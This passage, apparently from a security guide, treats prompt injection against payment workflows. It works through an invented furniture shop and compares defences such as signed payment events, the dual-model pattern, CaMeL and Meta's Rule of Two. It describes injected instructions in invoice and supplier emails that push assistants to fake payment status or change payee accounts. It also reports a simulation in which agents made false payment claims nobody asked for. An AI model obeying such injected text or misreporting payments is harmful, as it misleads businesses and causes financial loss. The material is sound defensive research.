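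Barracuda's October findings also concern attempts. Mascellino reports that the emails had a malicious attachment for the recipient and an injection that could make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, asking the employee to change a supplier's payment details. The employee would have had to act on that summary before any money moved. The October invoice campaign observed by Sublime Security also has no confirmed loss.

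This evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that criminals are trying prompt injection against workflows that handle money and that some models would comply. The lack of confirmed losses is only partly reassuring, because a payment an agent makes by mistake can look like any other payment in the company's records.

### Expected losses for the furniture shop

Even a low success rate can be expensive if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose again that 10 of the shop's 10,000 monthly messages are hostile, and that 2 percent of hostile messages get a dining table released without payment. This is an illustrative rate, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar ones in Guo and colleagues' office workflows. The expected loss is:

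10 × 0.02 × €1,240 = €248 a month

The shop would have about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of losing at least one table in a given month, and on average it would lose one every five months. It might reasonably accept that as a cost of doing business.

Now suppose that one attacker sends 200 hostile messages. If every attempt has the same 2 percent chance, whatever happened to the others, the probability of at least one success is:

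1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four attempts would succeed, costing €4,960 if each released a different table. Only the number of attempts has changed, and the model is no weaker than before.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If an attacker sends the same email twice, the model will probably respond to it in the same way. In an extreme case, 2 percent of hostile emails might always work and the other 98 percent never. Sending one randomly chosen email 200 times would then succeed with a probability of only 2 percent, not 98. More generally, if the chance of success p varies from one email or situation to another but stays the same on every retry, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

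1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

This is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the simple formula, and it can be much lower.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late-2025 figures from Gray Swan for how often very strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

| Attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
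| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

An attacker who sees which emails fail can write better ones, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the text classifier. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the standard deviation (a measure of how much teams differed) would also have been about 89. It was 426, because some teams succeeded almost immediately while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

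An employee who notices 50 strange emails about the same order can block the sender, stopping the remaining 150 attempts. But if an early email works and nobody notices, the attacker can reuse it for other orders. The shop would then lose several tables in the same week after months without losing any, which would be hard to predict from an average loss of €248 a month.

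## Confirming payments from payment data

Repeated attempts help an attacker only because an email can change an order's payment status. The furniture shop can prevent this by letting only a payment event mark an order as paid. A payment event is a signed notice from a bank or payment provider that a payment has changed state. The model may still record that a customer claims to have paid, but it never handles payment events, so 200 hostile emails are no more likely to get an order marked as paid than one.

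Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, publishes instructions for receiving payment events. A business gives Stripe an address on its server, and Stripe sends a notice there when, for example, a customer's bank confirms a payment. The business's code then checks the notice, updates the order's status and emails the customer.

### Verifying the signature

The address has to be reachable from the internet, so anyone can send a fake notice to it. Stripe warns that fake notices could cause a business to fulfil orders or modify records. To prevent this, Stripe and the shop share a secret key, which Stripe uses to sign each notice:

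signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, timestamp + "." + notice)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard calculation, and nobody can produce the right result without the key. The shop's code repeats the calculation and compares the two signatures, which won't match if someone has changed even one digit of the amount. The timestamp protects against an attacker who copies a real notice and sends it again later, because Stripe's software by default rejects notices more than five minutes old.

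PayPal uses another method in an older notification system that it still supports. The shop sends an exact copy of the notice back to PayPal, which replies "VERIFIED" or "INVALID".

Some payment plugins for online shops have accepted payment notices without verifying who sent them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0656* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a plugin with this flaw, which let outsiders mark unpaid orders as paid. WPScan's *ePayco Payment Gateway for WooCommerce < 8.4.7* (2026) reports a similar flaw in another plugin. A third plugin, listed in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, could check signatures but accepted forged notices until the shop entered its secret key, which was blank by default. None of these flaws involved a language model, so preventing a model from setting the payment status is of little use if the shop accepts unsigned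 notices.

A valid signature on a payment notice is good evidence of payment because the company that signs the notice also handles the money. The shop's own confirmation emails also have valid signatures, but they only repeat what is recorded in the orders table.

### Matching the order, amount and currency

A genuine payment notice can still be for a different order or for too little money. PayPal tells merchants to check that the payment is complete, that it went to their account, and that the amount and currency are correct. The currency matters because 1,240 Japanese yen is worth less than €10.

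The shop can save the provider's payment number with order 4417 when it first asks the customer for money. When the notice arrives, the code uses that number to find the order, without interpreting anything the customer wrote.

The expected price must come from the shop's own data. In Tenable's test, a chat message changed the price of a trip to $0. If an email could change the price of order 4417 in the same way, a real payment of one cent could pass the amount check.

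Stripe's *Set up and deploy a webhook* describes "thin" notices, which contain only a reference to whatever has changed, not the payment details. The shop's code uses the reference to fetch the current payment record from Stripe and compares the order with that record.

### Discarding duplicates

Stripe may deliver the same notice more than once, and it keeps retrying for up to three days if the shop's server does not confirm receipt. Each notice has an ID, so the code can record the IDs it has processed and ignore repeats. Stripe also sometimes generates two separate notices for one change. The code can recognise these by comparing the payment ID and the type of notice.

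A workflow can safely mark an order "paid" twice, but it should not ship the goods twice. Stripe's *Fulfill orders* tells businesses to fulfil an order only once per payment. It recommends starting fulfilment both when the payment notice arrives and when the customer returns to the shop's website, so the same code may run twice at the same moment.

Crashes can cause the opposite error, leaving a paid order marked as unpaid. Stripe asks for a quick confirmation of receipt, before slower work such as marking an invoice as paid. If the shop confirms receipt and then crashes without having saved the notice, Stripe has no reason to send it again. The shop should therefore save the notice first, confirm receipt, and process it afterwards. It should also save the notice's ID and the order's new status in a single database operation. Otherwise, a crash after saving the ID but before updating the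 status could make the code discard the next attempt as a duplicate.

### Changing the status

The orders table now needs more than "paid" and "unpaid". "Settled" replaces "paid" and means that the money has arrived.

| Current status | New status | What permits the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid | Claimed | The model reports that the customer says they have paid |
| Unpaid or claimed | Pending | A verified notice that a payment is under way |
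| Unpaid, claimed or pending | Settled | A verified notice that the full amount has arrived |
| Pending | Unpaid | A verified notice that the payment has failed |
| Settled | Refunded | A verified notice that the money has gone back to the customer |

Ordinary code refuses every other change. The software that handles the model's output can make only the first one.

The difference between pending and settled payments matters because some payments take days and then fail. According to Stripe's *Payment status updates*, "processing" can mean that a bank debit is still under way, whereas "succeeded" means that the business has the money in its account and can fulfil the order. With a bank transfer, Stripe can report a completed checkout before any money is available, so code that ships goods on that notice alone would ship them before the money arrives.

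Stripe does not guarantee that notices arrive in the order it generated them. In the table, an order can therefore go straight from "claimed" to "settled" and cannot go back to "pending" if an older notice arrives late.

The shop also has to keep monitoring payment events after an order has settled. Stripe records later refunds and disputes on the individual charge, while the payment still shows "succeeded", so software that checked only the payment would not detect that the money had gone back. PayPal's *Introducing IPN* lists refunds, reversals and chargebacks (payments that a customer disputes through their card company) among the events it reports.

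### Sending a fixed message

Once the order has settled, the shop's code fills in a template:

*We have received [amount] for order [order number]. We will contact you to arrange delivery.*

The amount and order number come from the saved record and the address from the customer's account, not from the model. The code should read the record again just before sending, in case the status has changed while the message was waiting. commercetools' *Order events for Stripe Agentic Commerce Suite* describes how the company's shop software does this, fetching the latest order before building each update it sends to Stripe.

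Letting the model consult the payment records and write the message itself would be more flexible, but access to the records does not guarantee that the message will be true. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between models running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The emails contained 137 false claims about payments, although nobody had attacked the models or told them to deceive. The models could have checked each claim with a banking tool, and in 73 percent of cases the model had read its bank records within the previous simulated day.

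The models were competing for profit, so a shop's assistant might well make fewer false claims. The researchers could not tell whether the models' false claims were deliberate. Whatever the cause, a template filled by code would have shown the recorded figure.

### Order 4417 with a false claim

Suppose that the customer for order 4417 writes that the money went out yesterday, although it didn't.

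| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The model reads the email | It reports a claim of payment |
| Software updates the orders table | The status changes from "unpaid" to "claimed" |
| Software replies to the customer | A fixed message says the shop will confirm when the money arrives |
| Software looks for a matching payment event | There is none |
| Software decides on the goods | The dining table stays in the warehouse |

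The false claim of payment stops at the second step. The database records only that the customer claimed to have paid, which is true. An injected instruction gets no further. If a hijacked model returns "settled", the code rejects the change because the model is not allowed to set that status.

A false claim can still have small effects. If the shop stops sending payment reminders for claimed orders, a customer could avoid them indefinitely by emailing occasionally. The shop could let each claim expire after, say, five working days and ignore repeated claims if no payment has arrived. It also has to make sure that employees don't treat a claimed order as paid when a customer is in a hurry.

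If the customer does pay a week later, the provider sends a payment event and the order settles without anyone reading another email. The shop still processes honest customers' orders automatically, but those customers now wait for the money to arrive.

### Finbot

A fixed confirmation covers only one situation, but customers also ask why a payment failed or how much of a refund has arrived. *Finbot* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source assistant for such questions. It can read records but cannot make payments or refunds, and it uses invented data.

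Finbot first has to find the right payment. In one example, a customer with four payments of $200 asks how much the company refunded. Finbot asks up to two questions to narrow the options, then has the customer confirm a record. The researchers tested this step in 224 simulated conversations with eight possible records, using two models to play the customers. If Finbot had acted on its best guess, it would have selected the wrong record 26 percent of the time with one model and 21 percent with the other. With confirmation, the rates were 2.2 and 4.0 percent. However, only 49 and 66 percent of conversations ended with the right record confirmed, and most of the rest ended without a choice.

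After that, a model drafts an answer, and ordinary code compares it with the record. The code checks that each figure appears in the record and that the draft uses it for the right thing. If a record shows a $200 payment and a $50 refund, "Refund amount: $200" is false even though $200 appears in the record. A draft that fails gets one repair. If the repair also fails, code builds an answer from the record or quotes the relevant policy. If neither is possible, Finbot declines to answer.

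The researchers deliberately introduced faults into drafts to test the checks. For one test, they altered answers in 60 ways that kept a real figure but gave it the wrong meaning or took it from the wrong record. Checking that figures came from the right record caught 12, and checking their meaning as well caught all 60. The researchers had written these cases while developing the software, so the perfect score does not predict how well the checks would do on unfamiliar wording. A larger test, without the checks on meaning, gave more mixed results. These are the results for drafts that had passed before the researchers added the fault:

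| Fault added to the draft | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | 372 of 372 |
| Added fee | 372 of 372 |
| Wrong status | 394 of 438 |
| Wrong date | 172 of 372 |
| Wrong reason code | 58 of 186 |
| Added web link | 0 of 186 |

Introducing faults shows whether the software detects a bad draft and recovers from it, but not how often a model would make such mistakes by itself. A separate review of drafts by Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, gives some idea of the frequency. Nine of the 128 drafts confused an expected date with an actual one, much the same error as treating a pending payment as settled.

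The faults also never changed the records. If the orders table already falsely listed order 4417 as "paid", Finbot's checks would approve an answer saying that the customer had paid. Checks of this kind therefore make sense only after payment events control the record.

In another small test with 30 new cases, Finbot released no wrong answers, but its checks also blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts. Nandi and colleagues did not compare Finbot with a system that always uses templates, and they claim no advantage for model-written answers. The shop has little reason to use model-written answers for payment confirmations when templates are simpler.

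### Finding and correcting errors

Even with this design, an employee can change the wrong order or a programmer can make a mistake. Recovery is much easier if the database records the source of each field. A "settled" entry would carry the ID of its payment event, and a "claimed" entry would carry the ID of the email. Stripe's events cannot change after creation, so a payment event's ID always refers to the same evidence. If the shop later finds a hostile email, it can list every field that came from that email. It can also search for settled orders without a payment event, which should not exist.

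Reconciliation finds errors that don't appear in the order's own history. The shop compares its orders with the provider's payments, then compares the provider's payouts with the money in its bank account. The second comparison is difficult because one payout can combine many payments. Stripe's *Bank reconciliation* describes a monthly summary that links the two.

An order marked as settled without a matching payment points to a false "paid", while a payment without a settled order suggests that the shop missed a notice. The earlier workflow would have shipped the dining table for order 4417 long before a monthly comparison. A nightly comparison could catch the error in time if the warehouse released only orders that had passed it.

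A workflow can likewise hold each outgoing confirmation in a queue until the next comparison with the payment data, so that a false one is easy to delete. A ten-minute delay achieves very little if nothing checks the order in that time.

When the shop finds a false entry, it should add a correcting entry and keep the original. For order 4417, the shop would add a line that subtracts €1,240 from the money received, restores the customer's debt and refers to the line it corrects. PayPal records refunds and reversals like this, giving each a new transaction ID and including the ID of the original payment. Overwriting "paid" with "unpaid" would hide that employees had seen the order marked as paid for three weeks, which the shop may need to know in a dispute.

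### Effects that cannot be undone

Corrections work inside the shop's own systems. They are much less useful once something has left the shop.

| Effect | Can the shop reverse it? |
| --- | --- |
| False status or accounting entry | Yes, with a correction |
| Message waiting in a queue | Yes, by deleting it |
| Delivered email | No, it can only send a second email |
| Delivered dining table | Only if the customer returns it or a court helps |
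| Refund sent to the wrong person | Often only with that person's cooperation |
| Disclosed customer data | No |

Stripe's *Bank transfer payments* states that customers' transfers cannot be reversed unless they are in US or Canadian dollars. A settled euro transfer for order 4417 is therefore stronger evidence of payment than a card payment, which the customer might dispute weeks later. The bank has five days to reverse a US transfer made through the ACH network, so a cautious shop might wait that long before shipping something expensive.

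### When the only proof is a screenshot

Many small businesses do not use a payment provider that sends signed notices. Their customers pay by bank transfer and send a PDF, a forwarded bank email or a screenshot as proof, and the business may believe it has no better evidence.

A business can nearly always check for a payment itself, because the money is supposed to arrive in its own account. An employee can take the amount, date and reference from the screenshot and look for a matching payment in the account. PhilSTAR L!fe's *Be vigilant* reports that GCash, a payment app in the Philippines, has warned users about AI-generated screenshots of transactions and told them to check the transaction list in the app. The Philippine bank BDO gave similar advice in 2020, when scammers were using ordinary photo editors.

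The shop can do this without new technology. Each morning, an employee or a simple program goes through the bank's transaction list and marks the matching orders as settled. The bank's list then replaces the payment event. Customers may have to wait a day longer, which is a minor delay for a €1,240 order but may be too long for a café selling a sandwich.

Some countries also have an independent way to check a transfer. El Cronista reports that Mexico's central bank lets people check the status of transfers made through its SPEI system by consulting an electronic payment receipt. The business has to do this lookup itself, because a copy of the receipt attached to an email could be forged.

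A business may still decide to ship before the money arrives, perhaps because it has dealt with the customer for years. That is a decision to give credit, and the business should record it as credit. The order would stay "claimed", the debt would remain in the accounts, and reminders would continue. If a business cannot see the account, for instance because a partner collects the money, the partner has to confirm the payment through a channel that customers cannot write to.

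### Real payments matched to the wrong order

Payment events prove that money arrived, but the shop can still assign it to the wrong order. This happens most easily with bank transfers, where the customer types in the amount and the reference.

Stripe's *Reconciliation* explains how the company matches euro transfers to invoices and payments. Stripe first looks for an invoice or payment with the same reference. If that fails, it searches for one to five open items that add up to exactly the available amount, preferring the smallest group. If no group fits, it pays off as many invoices as it can in full, starting with the oldest due, and puts anything left towards other open payments.

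Suppose the customer has three open orders, one for the dining table at €1,240 and two for sets of chairs at €620 each. The customer wants the chairs first and sends €1,240 without a reference. Stripe's rule would choose the dining table, because one order is a smaller group than two. The shop would then confirm and ship the wrong order, even though the payment is genuine and the amount is exact. The loss is limited, since the customer still owes €1,240 for the chairs.

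Crediting a payment to the wrong customer is worse, because one customer gets furniture without paying and the other gets reminders for a bill they have paid. Stripe reduces this risk by giving customers virtual account numbers to pay into, and a business can ask for access to move money that reaches the wrong customer's balance. A shop with a single ordinary bank account can match payments only by the sender's name, the amount and the description. If it lets a model interpret untidy descriptions, anyone who sends two cents can write text that the model will read, as the test at bunq showed. The shop can avoid that problem by using code that accepts only an exact order number and leaves everything else for an employee.

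Amounts don't always match either. A customer may mistype the amount, and fees can reduce an international transfer. If €1,225 arrives for order 4417, the code should leave the order unsettled unless the difference is within a tolerance the shop fixed in advance.

An employee who finds such a payment has to assign the money in Stripe as well as correct the orders table. After 75 days, Stripe automatically tries to return unassigned money to the customer's bank account. Even though the customer had paid and nobody had lied, the shop could then have delivered the dining table and recorded the order as settled without having the money.

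## Separating untrusted text from consequential steps

Payment events show whether a customer has paid, but much of the furniture shop's mail is about things no bank can confirm, such as delivery date changes, chair returns and suppliers' price quotes. A model has to read these messages and the workflow has to act on them, so the shop needs a workflow in which a model that has read a hostile email can do very little harm.

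In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind such workflows: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents.

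Later results support their doubts about filters and training. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises work by 14 researchers who adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

### Fixing the actions in advance

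In the action-selector pattern, the model reads a request and picks from a list of actions that programmers wrote beforehand. It outputs only that choice, sometimes with values to fill in a template. The model never sees what the action returned, so hostile text in the results cannot reach it. But the agent can't handle requests the programmers did not foresee, or tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

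In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software blocks any call not on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but the model reads the entry before it writes the email, so the text can still change what the email says.

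An agent with a fixed plan cannot change it in response to what it finds, so a database assistant, for instance, can't look at a result and decide to run another query. Limiting an agent to a short list of permitted calls doesn't necessarily make it safe. If a file assistant can only find and move files, an attacker could still get it to find confidential ones and move them to a public network drive.

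### Isolating the model that reads

The map-reduce pattern gives each outside document to a separate model that has no tools that could cause harm. Each model may return only a limited answer, such as a number or a yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers.

An assistant might use this pattern to find the month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. An attacker could get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same thing by sending an invoice. The file couldn't affect how the assistant treats the other files. The pattern does not suit tasks that depend on comparing the wording of several documents, because the models that read the documents don't pass on their wording.

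*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed a more general division of work. A privileged model takes the user's instruction, plans the steps and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. If it extracts an email address, ordinary software stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model can use the variable in a tool call without seeing the address. The privileged model therefore can't adapt its plan to anything in the text.

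In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted text comes in. The program can contain loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of calls. Untrusted text can supply values for the program's variables, but it cannot add a tool call. The pattern fails when nobody can work out the steps in advance.

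Context minimisation is for cases where the user is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and tries to manipulate it into giving a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message. The model writes its reply using the query's result, without access to the manipulation attempt or anything else the customer wrote, such as a question about colours.

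### Two patterns in the furniture shop

In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest patterns for a furniture retailer's chatbot, including the action selector. The shop from the earlier example could use an action selector with four actions for customer emails.

| The model's choice | What the code does |
| --- | --- |
| Customer says they have paid | Marks the order "claimed" and sends a fixed reply |
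| Customer wants another delivery date | Sends a link to the delivery page, where the customer has to log in |
| Customer wants to return something | Sends a link to the returns page, where the customer has to log in |
| Anything else | Puts the email in an employee's queue |

If the customer for order 4417 injects an instruction to release the dining table, the model can still choose only from these four actions, none of which releases goods. The attacker can at most make it choose the wrong one, which wastes a few minutes of an employee's time or produces an irrelevant reply that goes only to the address on the order.

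The shop gives up some automation. If a customer sends one email asking for Saturday delivery, a discount on two more chairs and a darker varnish, they have to wait for an employee, whereas a less restricted agent might have handled all three requests.

Map-reduce suits comparing suppliers' quotes. If the shop asks eight suppliers for the price of a dining table and one model reads all the quotes together, hostile text in one quote can make the model misreport the other seven. If a separate model reads each quote and code picks the lowest price, a dishonest supplier can distort only its own price. It could still win with a false price of €1, but it would gain little if the shop's code also used that price for the order. The shop would lose delivery times and minimum quantities unless it added fields for them.

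### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

The dual-model pattern has a weakness that Willison missed. In the standard example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker even though it follows its plan exactly.

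Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system, CaMeL, to prevent it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

For example, an employee of the shop might ask the system to pay the invoice in the latest email from Oakline, an invented supplier. The privileged model sees only that request. It turns the request into a program written in a restricted version of the programming language Python, along these lines:

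```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Oakline")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter, the software that runs the program, executes each line:

1. It fetches the email and attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
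2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. Both values come from the email, so both inherit its tags.
3. Before sending any money, it runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that receives the name of the tool, the values and their tags. The policy allows or refuses the call.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, express a suitable policy for payments in formal logic. In words, it is:

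allow send_money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text

The last line of the program above breaks this rule, so no money leaves the account. The result is the same whether the email was hostile or honest, because the process does not depend on recognising an attack.

The employee could instead ask the system to pay a particular purchase order. The program would then take the amount from the order and the account number from the shop's own supplier records. A policy can also send a doubtful call to a person for approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may tire of checking them.

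CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the possible paths through a program before it starts. If a path breaks a policy, the extension describes the problem to the privileged model so the model can repair the program. The extension simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

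The tags can also be wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL could lose track of a secret when a program skipped a line. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change and the flag stays "yes" with no secrecy tag, even though it now reveals that the balance is not low. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after it was inserted into a longer piece of text. They built an alternative system whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs.

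### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark with a simulated office assistant, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Two other groups that ran CaMeL in 2026 got much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues tested it on the 16 banking tasks.

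| Test | Tasks completed by CaMeL | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, all of AgentDojo | 77% | 84% for an undefended system |
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 30% | 61% for SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks only | 37.5% | 67% to 71% for CaMeL without its policies |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the models and set-ups differed. Garby and colleagues also used so few tasks that their 95 percent confidence interval for CaMeL runs from about 11 to 64 percent. But their test suggests that CaMeL's policies cause much of the drop in completed tasks, since the same system completed far more with the policies off.

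Some tasks in the benchmark require actions that a strict policy forbids. In one, the assistant must read a text file and make a payment according to its contents. A refusal counts as a failed task, even though the policy worked as intended.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, gets around this by letting the program declare, before the agent has read anything hostile, that it will accept a particular untrusted value. Randori completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks with three models, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the declaration, Randori blocked that attack but also could not complete the task when the file was genuine.

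In 97 of the same study's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task. Planning before reading should stop these attacks without any policy. There was one surprising exception, a task that asked the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction the file might contain, which gave an attacker access to every tool.

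The furniture shop would probably lose much less flexibility than the assistant in these AgentDojo tests, which has to handle whatever its user asks. The shop's workflow does the same few things thousands of times, so a programmer can write its plan and policies once and test them on old emails. An owner who wants an assistant for miscellaneous office work would face a much harder choice, because every unusual request might need a new exception.

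### False values in permitted steps

A fixed plan helps little if it already contains the harmful step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that planning before the model reads anything untrusted ensures that only planned calls can run, but does not necessarily protect the data passed to them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a related problem, branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which planned branch a program takes.

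The original workflow for order 4417 would have this problem even if a privileged model wrote it from the shop's instructions alone:

```
status = ask_quarantined_model("Has the customer paid?", email)
if status == "paid":
    release_goods(order=4417)
```

An attacker can't add a refund or a second order to this program, but a false "paid" still makes it follow a branch the shop planned and ship the dining table. A policy against releasing goods on a condition taken from an email would also hold back honest customers' orders, because the tags record only where "paid" came from and can't show whether it is true. Here too, the status has to come from a payment event.

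In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured the difference between adding actions and changing values. The test application wrote medical reports from invented hospital records. The original design gave one agent all the data and tools. The new design split the job among several agents and gave each only the data and tools its part required. Code blocked any tool call not on an agent's list, and a filter screened incoming requests. Kearns ran the same 40 attack scenarios on both designs with five small commercial models.

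| What the attack tried to do | Success, original design | Success, new design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse tools, disclose data or replace the report | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Change the Covid-19 diagnosis through text in similar X-ray records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through text in the patient's hospital record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Of the 35 attacks that still worked on the new design, 32 changed the diagnosis. Writing a diagnosis was the agent's job, so limits on its tools and data could not rule out a false one. Kearns ran each scenario only once per model and changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped most. The new design also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5 to 86.5 percent, so isolation doesn't always make a system less useful.

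Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, found that a similar share of attacks still succeeded under much stricter enforcement. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access, and mathematical proofs show that certain versions enforce their access rules correctly. Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks with GPT-4o-mini and limited the agent to the functions each task needed. The attack success rate fell from 48 to 7 percent. Without an attack, the agent completed 58 percent of tasks, down from 68 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

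Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had the payment function so that it could pay a bill, and the attack used it to pay the attacker. The 7 percent figure is a best case, because Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's solutions. A company that has to choose permissions before it knows the task would probably allow more functions.

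### The Rule of Two

Developers who don't want to build anything as elaborate as CaMeL can start with a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrusted input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
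- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data and take actions such as sending messages should not run without supervision, which can be human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads spam, can search the user's inbox and can send messages. A hostile email could make it forward private correspondence. The developer could let it read only email from trusted senders, cut off its access to private data, or limit the people it can write to without approval.

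The furniture shop's original workflow had all three properties. It read customers' emails, had access to the orders table and changed the payment status by itself.

Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any combination of two properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without it can't change anything important. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

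On Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's orders table is itself a sensitive system, because a change to it can release a dining table. This gives a workflow that only marks orders as paid a third property, which a developer might miss because the workflow doesn't read anything private.

Meta lists agents' mistakes and misinformation in their answers among the problems the rule does not cover. For example, an agent that reads a supplier's email, can look up private records and cannot change anything follows the rule but can still give an employee a false amount.

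### When agents pass text to each other

A company can also follow the rule for each agent but break it across the system as a whole. Alhindi built a team of five agents for an accounts department. One read suppliers' emails, one compared invoices with orders, one approved payments, one made them, and a coordinator assigned the work and kept the bank's list of payees. Each agent had at most two of the properties, but they passed text to one another, so an instruction in an email could reach an agent that had access to private records and could change the payee list.

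Alhindi tested this with an email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice, a new bank account and a request for any AI assistant to update the supplier's details. The request reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7. No money went to the attacker because the approvals had used the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

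Alhindi then replaced the agent that read emails with a parser, an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each invoice. In another 40 runs, the request reached no agent and no account changed. The test covered only one team and one attack email, so the exact rates mean little, but they are what the design should produce, because the parser passed nothing else from the email to the agents.

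The parser worked because the accounts team needed only a few fields. It would not help a team that had to summarise complaints. For that kind of task, Alhindi suggests removing either private data or the power to act from any agent that the text can reach. The parser also cannot check whether the total on an invoice is correct, so the agent that compares invoices with orders still has to catch a false total. Alhindi acknowledges that the approval agent could approve a false invoice without breaking any access rule.

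### Data flow control in databases

Many of these designs require developers to know in advance what an agent will need. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) object that this limits agents to database queries developers wrote beforehand. They propose data flow control, in which the database enforces rules about where data may go, whichever agent or program sends the query.

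Their prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites each query so that it also checks the rules. One rule allows a new user's status to change only from "Created" to "Verified", and the database leaves the row unchanged if an agent tries any other change. The furniture shop could use such a rule for its payment statuses. A hijacked agent then couldn't move order 4417 straight from "settled" to "unpaid", whatever query it wrote. Programmers can already write such checks into each application or attach them to a table as triggers, which are small programs that run when the data changes. Summers and colleagues argue that application code easily misses cases and that triggers are hard to reason about.

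Another rule guards against stored injection by giving every row a "sanitized" field, which is false by default for anything a user or an agent wrote. Queries return only rows where the field is true, so a malicious product description can't reach the model until a person or a program has checked it. At bunq, where the test attack arrived in the description of a €0.02 transfer, the rule would hide that transfer from the assistant. Because the rule applies to whole rows, it would also hide every other transfer with an unchecked description, and the assistant could no longer give customers a complete list of their transactions.

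Summers and colleagues measured only the speed of FlowGuard, which added almost no time to most of the queries they tried. They did not test it against attacks. Its protection also depends on the check that marks a row as sanitised, and a check for injected instructions would let through a customer's false claim to have paid.

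## Checks and approvals before an action executes

Even if a workflow keeps untrusted text away from most of its steps, a model can still request a payment it shouldn't. An authorization check can stop the request before any money moves. For some actions, the code can also hold the request until a person approves it.

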